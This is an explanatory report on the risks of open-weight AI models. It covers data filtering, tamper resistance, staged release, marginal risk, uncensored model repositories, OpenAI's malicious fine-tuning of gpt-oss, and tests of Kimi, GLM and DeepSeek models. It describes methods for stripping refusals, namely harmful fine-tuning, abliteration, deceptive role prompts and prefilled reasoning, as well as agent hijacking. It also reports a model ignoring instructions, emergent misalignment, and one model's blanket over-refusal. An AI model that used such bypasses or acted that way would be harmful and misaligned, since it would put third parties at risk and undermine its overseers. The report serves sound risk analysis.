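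A second experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, on protein language models, suggests what happens without that obstacle. These models learn from protein sequences and can help biologists design new proteins, and developers usually publish them. When the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, their largest model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, mostly those of retroviruses, but not other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most $79 of computing. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not have to create them. Filtering is therefore much harder to undo when the removed knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

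An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. A method called *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. That argument seems too quick, because a beginner may need help to understand the paper or to choose between several. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of how a large model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool compares with one that has the knowledge on complex real-world tasks.

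The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much weaker than leading open models, so it matters whether filtering works at larger scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model was only as poor as one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. But 1.8 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and Casper and colleagues cite research that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so success in small models may not carry over.

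### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which provides a test of filtering in a leading open model, though Moonshot ran the test itself. The company had found some of this material mixed into a late stage of its training text, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

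The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the filtered K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. If these unverified figures are right, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Alex Colville, who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, gives the predecessor's score as 33, which means filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered version had gained.

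According to Colville, Moonshot said that better coding data in general had made the model better at hacking. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave the model the highest score of any open-weight model on its own hacking benchmarks. It also found that the model refused no questions on safety grounds.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific facts found in a small share of documents. A model can do without them and still write essays, explain cell biology or summarise a medical record. Hacking depends more on a general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code and work out how it will handle unexpected input, and programmers do much the same when looking for bugs. Ordinary code can therefore teach a model this skill even if the developer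 removes every hacking manual from the training data.

Hacking is also closer to the experiment in which the filtered models could read the abstract. The attacker often has the target's code or can see how the target responds, and can put that information in the prompt. Since a computer can quickly check whether an attack worked, an attacker could also train the model extensively by reinforcement learning without collecting any secret text. A filter that removed the skill itself would make the model less useful for finding and fixing flaws. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

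### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to let the model learn everything and then make its refusals hard to remove. For example, a developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that this fine-tuning has as little effect as possible.

The newest tests are in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which subjected 21 open-weight models, some with defences of this sort, to nine kinds of tampering. The researchers tried many settings for each attack, because badly chosen settings can make a weak defence look strong. They found a way to make every model comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability, and no defence held against a full-strength attack. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer. The tests covered only refusals, so they are not evidence against filtering.

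In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) says that the best defences applied after training usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. Researchers proposing new defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps, but these claims have not held up when other teams attacked the defences. Even a real improvement from 100 steps to 1,000 would deter few people because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attacker who can run 100 steps already has the chips, software and skill to run more. Needing more steps is therefore a much smaller obstacle for an attacker than needing data they can't get.

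### Delayed and staged release

A developer that is unsure about publishing can open a model in stages, first to a small group of testers, then as a public service, and finally as weights. Until the weights are out, it can watch for misuse, let outsiders test the model, and still decide to stop. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched it as a service but before the deadline for the weights, which was only 11 days after the launch. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing it. This is enough time to run some tests, but not to do much about any problems they reveal.

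Longer delays are possible. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had postponed its open model indefinitely to run more safety tests, and gpt-oss came out the following month. Delay makes a release safer only if the developer uses the time to improve the model or is willing to cancel. Otherwise, it gives defenders time to prepare, but the released model is just as dangerous.

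The service stage also gives an incomplete preview of misuse, because people who plan serious misuse may wait for a copy that nobody monitors. A developer can learn more by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer doing this as a step towards publishing the weights would not want to restrict the customers' training data, since the aim is to see realistic misuse while the release can still be cancelled.

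Some methods fall between a service and full publication. In a *split deployment*, the developer publishes part of the model and keeps the rest on its own servers, so nobody can run the whole model without the developer. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the private part, and it isn't known how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. Another idea is to publish encrypted weights and have the developer encrypt each input. Current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, around a hundred thousand times fewer than K3.1 Pro's roughly three trillion.

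Özcan and colleagues propose a general rule for staged release, in which the degree of openness depends on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. The rule would help a conscientious developer decide how openly to release a model, but it would do little about releases by the least careful developer, which matter most, unless governments or other developers could make everyone follow it.

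### The benefits of publication

Nearly all the research on protecting open models relies on open weights. Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models because their developers had published the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study what filtering does inside a model. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1. A closed developer can give outside researchers similar access, but it decides who gets it and on what terms.

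Open weights also let outsiders find faults that the developer missed or did not report. According to Colville, researchers at the AI company Cohere ran one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on their own machines. In fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, the model tried to upload a short line of text to an Alibaba server. Several security companies reproduced the findings and thought the cause was more likely an accident in training than a deliberate back door, though none ruled out the latter.

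A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, which is a major privacy advantage. But if the model can use the network, the hospital still has to check what the model sends.

Publishing a model's weights can also lower prices, because any company with enough hardware can offer the model and compete with its developer. In July 2025 Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K2, while OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for a comparable model. An analyst quoted by TechTarget suspected that Moonshot was selling below cost to gain customers, so the difference may overstate the saving from openness. The wider economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models, so they inferred the benefit from older kinds of openness. According to one study they cite, open-source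 software should contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

Publishing weights spreads power, which is the benefit that counts most directly against the risk of catastrophe. If a few companies control all the capable models, they decide who may use them and at what price, and a government that controls those companies gains the same power. Even careful companies could abuse this position, or lose it to someone who would. Casper, who spends much of his time trying to make open models safer, says it is hard to overstate how much good they do by spreading influence and making safety research possible.

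Almost every release brings these benefits, but the risk of catastrophe comes from a few abilities in a few models. That is a good argument for filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, which seems to preserve nearly all the benefits. Hacking has no such easy compromise, because defenders want the same skills as attackers.

### Marginal risk and how it adds up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add. It argues that an assessor should specify the threat, estimate the risk and the strength of defences without open models, and then look for evidence of what open models add. The assessor should also ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the assessment. Showing that someone could use an open model for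 harm isn't enough. For instance, a study may show that a model can describe how to grow a pathogen, but this is weak evidence of added risk if the same person could have learned as much from a search engine. When Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with this standard, they found the evidence insufficient to say how much risk open models added.

Whether the release of K3.1 Pro added risk depends heavily on which models it is compared with. It seems to meet Moonshot's own standard of not extending the outer limit of cyber capability, since Colville reports that Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored 3 percentage points higher on an important benchmark. But Anthropic can monitor what people do with Mythos 5 and close their accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid this would compare K3.1 Pro with other open models, and Artificial Analysis found it better at hacking than any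 of them, so by that comparison the release did add risk.

Even with the right comparison, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with existing models, and everyone accepts a release if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current value. The first release raises it from 1% to 1.1%. After 24 such releases the chance is 9.8%, although each one met this standard. Casper says a powerful new open model appears every few weeks, so 24 releases could take two years or less.

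The objection applies only when each model gives attackers something new. Ten equally capable models help an attacker little more than one does, because the attacker needs only one of them. When capability keeps rising, assessors could compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026, instead of with the latest release. Someone would then have to set a limit on the total increase since that date and refuse the release that exceeded it, even if that release added no more than earlier ones did. No institution has the authority to do this for developers in every country.

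## People and firms that modify open models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives whoever downloads them most of the choices that determine how dangerous the model is. Someone who fine-tunes the model can decide which requests it refuses, which tools it can use and who gets the result. In terms of risk, that person is a developer, even though someone else paid for the expensive part of the training. If the original developer was careful and the modifier is reckless, the modifier's precautions are what matter. Casper and colleagues add that it is harder to establish who is accountable for harm when a model has passed through several hands, often in different countries.

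People and firms that modify an open model can make it riskier by deliberately removing its refusals, accidentally weakening them while training it for something else, or giving it new abilities.

### Removing refusals on purpose

People use Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, to openly share models that don't refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on the site whose makers had removed the safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, most of which other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its output.

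People published about 89 of these originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work came into use, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The tool accounted for roughly half of the new models, so other methods may have become more common too, though a fifth of all the originals have no record of the method used.

An earlier count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in all, although one person or program can download a model many times. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of them as violating its content policy.

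Many of the people who want these models have no plans to hurt anyone. The search company Perplexity, for instance, published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended models without refusals. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and judged that the rest could be used for good or bad purposes. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned one with its refusals removed, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

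Most of this activity has little to do with catastrophe. About 41% of the models 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them easy to run on a laptop but much weaker than the best open models. Removing refusals also doesn't always work well. In a separate study that 10a Labs cites, the modified models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

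Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that people who modify a model can weaken its refusals by accident. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on a popular collection of harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. This is probably because harmless training data contains few examples of refusing. Removing safeguards deliberately was even easier, as fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service broke those of its closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $0.20.

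Those models are now old, but the problem remains. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still lists accidental loss of safeguards among the main risks of open models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai produced the framework jointly. They warn that a model's original safety training may not survive ordinary customisation.

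Fine-tuning can accidentally do more than weaken a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect also appeared in open models, most strongly in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

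A firm could plausibly make this mistake by training on a large collection of unchecked code. Testing only for refusals might not reveal the damage, because the model in the experiment refused harmful requests more often than a model trained simply to comply with them.

Accidental changes from fine-tuning add little to the risk of misuse, because a determined attacker can already download a model whose refusals someone removed deliberately. They matter more when a firm gives a model access to its computers and lets it work unsupervised. The danger then comes from the model's own behaviour, and the firm may not know that its fine-tuning has changed that behaviour.

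### Adding capability

A modifier who wants a more capable model can train it further or connect it to better tools, which is often cheaper. Booz Allen's attack harness raised a low-scoring closed model to the level of a far stronger one, and someone could connect similar software to an open model. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity programs built on models without refusals. It describes them as conventional applications whose malicious purpose, if any, comes from their instructions and tools rather than from further training.

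There is much less public evidence that anyone has made an open model far more dangerous by training it. Anyone who did so for a bad purpose would have little reason to publish the results. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which tried it on its own model.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch.

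The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and at hacking, using 264 practice puzzles.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open rivals, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

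| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats | 1 point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
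| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on the long questions about threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20% on those questions, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

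The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a program for flaws in private, but doing so against a live system would probably alert its owner.

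Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What the test can rule out

The study is good evidence that, in August 2025, an attacker with a few million dollars and OpenAI's own training methods could not have made gpt-oss much better than o3. Most attackers would have had worse methods. The study is far more informative than testing only the released version, which would have scored zero on one of the most worrying tests.

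The study is less informative about later attackers, who can use tools that did not exist in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their attack software was fairly simple and their training data limited, and that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved it further. The true worst case could therefore be worse than the "worst case" this one team achieved.

OpenAI's comparison with rival models is flawed because it fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. If it had fine-tuned Kimi K2 in the same way, gpt-oss would probably have looked like even less of an advance. That would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk to what was already there, but it would not show that the total risk from open models was low.

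Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI put its "High" threshold in the right place. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six. The remaining one was to publish clear criteria for "High", and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the experts in three of four biology tests, so the verdict on biology may have depended heavily on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols.

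METR's review had limits too. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by METR and the other outside reviewers.

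### Judging a model by its worst modification

Tse and colleagues would have developers plan for a well-resourced attacker, meaning one with expertise, private data, money and compute comparable to those of a developer's own team. They would judge an open model by the most that such an attacker could extract from it through fine-tuning. They would allow full publication only if the remaining risk were broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions.

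They argue that people with few resources can download versions of a model that better-resourced people have made. They divide potential modifiers and users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. If one professional team publishes a dangerous version, ordinary users can download it too. A developer who tests only what an amateur could do would therefore underestimate what amateurs will eventually be able to download.

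This standard is stricter than the one OpenAI used. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. OpenAI's threat model did not include such a firm, but the 2026 proposal would require developers to consider it.

The rule is too strict if it counts everything a powerful modifier could do with a model as an effect of its release. Suppose a released model scores 50 on some scale of dangerous capability. A rich laboratory could raise it to 65, but could also build its own model that scores 60, so the release adds only 5 points to what that laboratory can achieve. A professional team that could reach 30 alone and 62 with the released model gains 32 points. A release may therefore matter most for modifiers who can improve a leading model but can't train one, which is roughly the attacker OpenAI had in mind.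 Still, a laboratory that could build a dangerous model from scratch might never do so, and might produce one only because the release made it easy.

Tse and colleagues soften their rule by considering marginal risk. A model well below the closed frontier would need only light testing, so most small developers would avoid heavier testing. But such a model could still be the most dangerous one available to download, in which case light testing would be a mistake.

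A developer also cannot measure the most that anyone could extract from a model. It can only try hard and then allow a margin for people who will try harder, and nobody knows how large that margin should be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should at least describe the attacker before they run the tests, covering technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. "Well-resourced" alone is too vague, because a rich team without a biologist might get less out of a model than a poorer team with one. Fixing the description in advance also makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

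With those changes, the rule seems reasonable for models that might help someone make a pathogen, because a single skilled modifier could spread the danger and the developer could not take the model back.

### Who the law holds responsible

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person or firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances". The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is one third of 10^25 calculations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23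 for others. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

For most modifiers above the threshold, the duties apply only to the modification and include summarizing the extra training data. But someone who modifies a model with systemic risk must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

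Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model comes near the threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and a modifier would have to use a third of that, or 700,000 hours, to become a provider. That would cost $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a budget in the millions, could fall on either side of the line. Someone who spent $100 would get 50 hours, or one fourteen-thousandth of the threshold.

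The biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives a similar result. They trained their models on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned them on 305 million. For a model of fixed size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so each pass through the fine-tuning text took about 0.06% of the original compute, or about 1/600 of the threshold.

The rule sensibly spares a hospital that adapts a model for its medical notes from the duties of a company that trains models from scratch. But the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. A start-up that used a lot of compute to teach a model Icelandic could become a provider, while someone who published a leading model with its refusals removed would not. Criminal law still covers people who use a model to commit a crime, but it mostly applies after the harm is done.

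A rule based on what a modification does, such as removing refusals from a model above a certain capability, would target the danger better but be harder to enforce. Regulators would have to test models instead of counting calculations, and many of the people and firms that modify models are anonymous or outside the EU.

### Many modifiers or a few skilled ones

The danger depends on whether anyone has modified the strongest models and made the result easy to get, which a few people can do. An attacker needs only one good version, and the next hundred versions of the same model add almost nothing, so the count of 3,471 originals is a poor measure of the danger.

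10a Labs found at least 1,055 people or groups who had removed safeguards, and 61% of them had published only one model. Distribution was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The number of programs using these models began to rise in mid-2025, months before the automated tool increased the supply, which suggests that convenience mattered more than the number of models. Hugging Face could make the models less convenient by closing a few large accounts, but it could not get rid of them because others keep copies. One of the three largest accounts disappeared after the researchers collected their data, and copies of its models remained available elsewhere.

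Skill matters even more for adding capability. Suppose twenty teams could each raise a published model to a dangerous level, and each has a 2% chance per year of publishing the result. The chance that at least one publishes within a year is about 33%. Adding a thousand hobbyists who can only remove refusals would not change that figure. After publication, though, the risk depends on how many people have the model and what they intend to do with it.

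The total number of people and firms that modify models does matter for accidental harm, because every firm that fine-tunes a model has its own chance of damaging it.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need anyone to remove a model's safety refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing on safety grounds when Artificial Analysis tested it.

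## How careful followers and open releasers have been, 2024–2026

Moonshot had nonetheless taken more care with that model than most open releasers had taken with theirs a year earlier. The claim about the least careful actor depends on followers taking fewer precautions than leaders. Outsiders can check this by looking at whether a developer published tests of dangerous abilities by the time it released a model, what safeguards the model had, and whether the developer delayed, weakened or withheld anything. A developer may do careful work in private, so a lack of public evidence of precautions is a weaker sign of carelessness than a bad test result.

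| Release | Published tests of dangerous abilities | Safeguards in the released model | Delay, reduction or withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | Cyber, chemical and biological attacks, by Meta | Trained refusals and an optional filter | None known |
| R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | None in the launch paper | Weak refusals, going by tests of a later version | None known |
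| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | None known | Little public evidence | None known |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Biology and hacking after hostile fine-tuning, by OpenAI | Trained refusals and some filtering of training data | Delayed for more tests |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | None on hacking from Z.ai | Refuses most openly malicious hacking requests, but not exploit-writing tasks | None known |
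| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Hacking, by UK AISI and CAISI | Did not stop hacking tasks | Service first, weights within days |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | Hacking, by Z.ai | Refusals that simple tricks usually defeat | Weights delayed by two weeks |
| Hy4 (Tencent, November 2026) | None known | No outside test known | Hacking ability reduced |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | Hacking, by Moonshot | Filtered training data, but no refusals on safety grounds | Hacking ability reduced |

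Before the summer of 2026, only the two American releases in the table came with published tests of dangerous abilities. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 had given volunteers no significant help with cyberattacks or planning chemical or biological attacks. The table covers prominent models, so it is a poor guide to the many smaller open releases.

### What developers publish before release

Z.ai's practice changed within two months. The American institute CAISI notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai reported no results for that model on hacking, safeguards or *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over a model that is working for someone else. According to The Next Web, Z.ai also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Such a framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.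 Z.ai did help Concordia AI write a general framework for open models in the same year.

In August Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 before releasing the model's weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-writing tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the gap had widened, with totals of 130 and 247.

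These are Z.ai's own figures. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model had one attempt at each of 1,507 CyberGym tasks, with no time limit and no web tools. The model's lead over Mythos 5 is about ten tasks.

Publishing such scores is more open than staying silent, but it is also good advertising. Security firms want models that find flaws, and a narrow win over a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations would strongly appeal to them. The scores also don't measure what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 after fine-tuning it. OpenAI had tried to measure this for gpt-oss a year earlier.

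Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published a preliminary joint assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. The assessment did not cover biology.

### Refusals and how testers phrase requests

The worst result for an open releaser dates from 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In one hijacking test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal the codes that protect online accounts in 37% of cases,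 compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filters DeepSeek uses in its service. That is the right test for a model anyone can download. One of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so open weights may not explain the whole difference. But NIST gives only a combined figure for the American models, and gpt-oss may have done worse than the closed ones.

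CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, presented the study as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a good reason to look carefully at which tests CAISI chose, but it does not easily explain a gap of 86 percentage points. Anyone who doubts DeepSeek's result can download the weights and repeat the test.

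CAISI's later work on GLM-5.2 was also partly favourable to a Chinese company. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious hacking requests that the testers wrote. It still refused most of them when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. Publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on it, although an automated search for new attacks made faster progress against it than against closed American models.

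CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks with no openly malicious purpose, allowing up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

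SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. SaferAI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were at most a few months ahead of GLM-5.2 at such work. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The two results probably differ because the testers framed their requests differently. GLM-5.2 tends to refuse hacking requests that state a criminal purpose, but it complies when the same work is presented as a technical task. A real attacker has no reason to state a criminal purpose, so SaferAI's result is more relevant to serious misuse. But security researchers ask for the same technical help, and a model that refuses as often as Opus 4.7 is of little use to them.

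SaferAI has no rival model to sell, but its executive director, Henry Papadatos, argues that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", so the result supports a policy he already favours. The main reason to believe it is that other testers found the same pattern. CAISI's ten tasks alone are compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26%, but Kimi K3 behaved similarly a few weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

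In these tests, GLM-5.2 did well at resisting hijacking, which protects the paying customer, whose agent might otherwise leak passwords. It did badly at refusing to write exploits, a safeguard that protects other people from the customer. One would expect these results from a developer that mostly responds to its customers.

### Two outside tests of GLM-5.3

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, without any changes to stop it refusing. Help Net Security reports that the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios and completed three. In the successful runs, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. Irregular had put the previous model through three sets of tests in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and that model did best on the bounded technical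 tasks. GLM-5.3 was the first Z.ai model to complete any of the longer scenarios.

In a separate experiment, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training. The model repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. This matters to a firm that gives the model access to its systems and relies on written instructions to limit what it does, though it has little to do with helping criminals.

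Irregular is an AI security company, so it benefits from worry about AI attacks of any kind. It has less to gain than Anthropic does from worry about open models in particular.

Anthropic published its own study on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points and the margin of error is about 4.6 points if the attempts were independent, so the test doesn't show which model is better. A harder internal test used 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in four of them and Mythos in six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero.

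*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes two experiments with human researchers. In one, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's code and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious webpage. In the other, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. That took eight hours of the model's work, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

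Anthropic's comparison made GLM-5.3 look closer to Anthropic's models than Z.ai's comparison did. Z.ai had compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 and reported a large gap in exploit writing, while Anthropic used the older Mythos Preview and found the two nearly equal. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, because Mythos Preview was the model whose hacking ability had led Anthropic to restrict access to it in April. But Anthropic was also competing with Z.ai and considering going public.

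The safeguard results also need to be read with care. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Without them, according to Tom's Hardware, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. A deceptive prompt that cast the model as an autonomous attacker worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's private reasoning for it, so that it had already begun to comply, worked 92% of the time. After *abliteration*, which alters the weights to suppress refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of requests and Flash 14%.

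Fasano and colleagues say that their attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. For abliteration and tampering with private reasoning, this is mostly because Claude is closed. Customers can't alter its weights, and Anthropic can stop them from writing its reasoning. Even a very careful developer could not prevent people from trying both on an open model. The deceptive prompt is a fairer comparison between Z.ai and Anthropic, and Z.ai did much worse on it.

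### Closed followers and safety ratings

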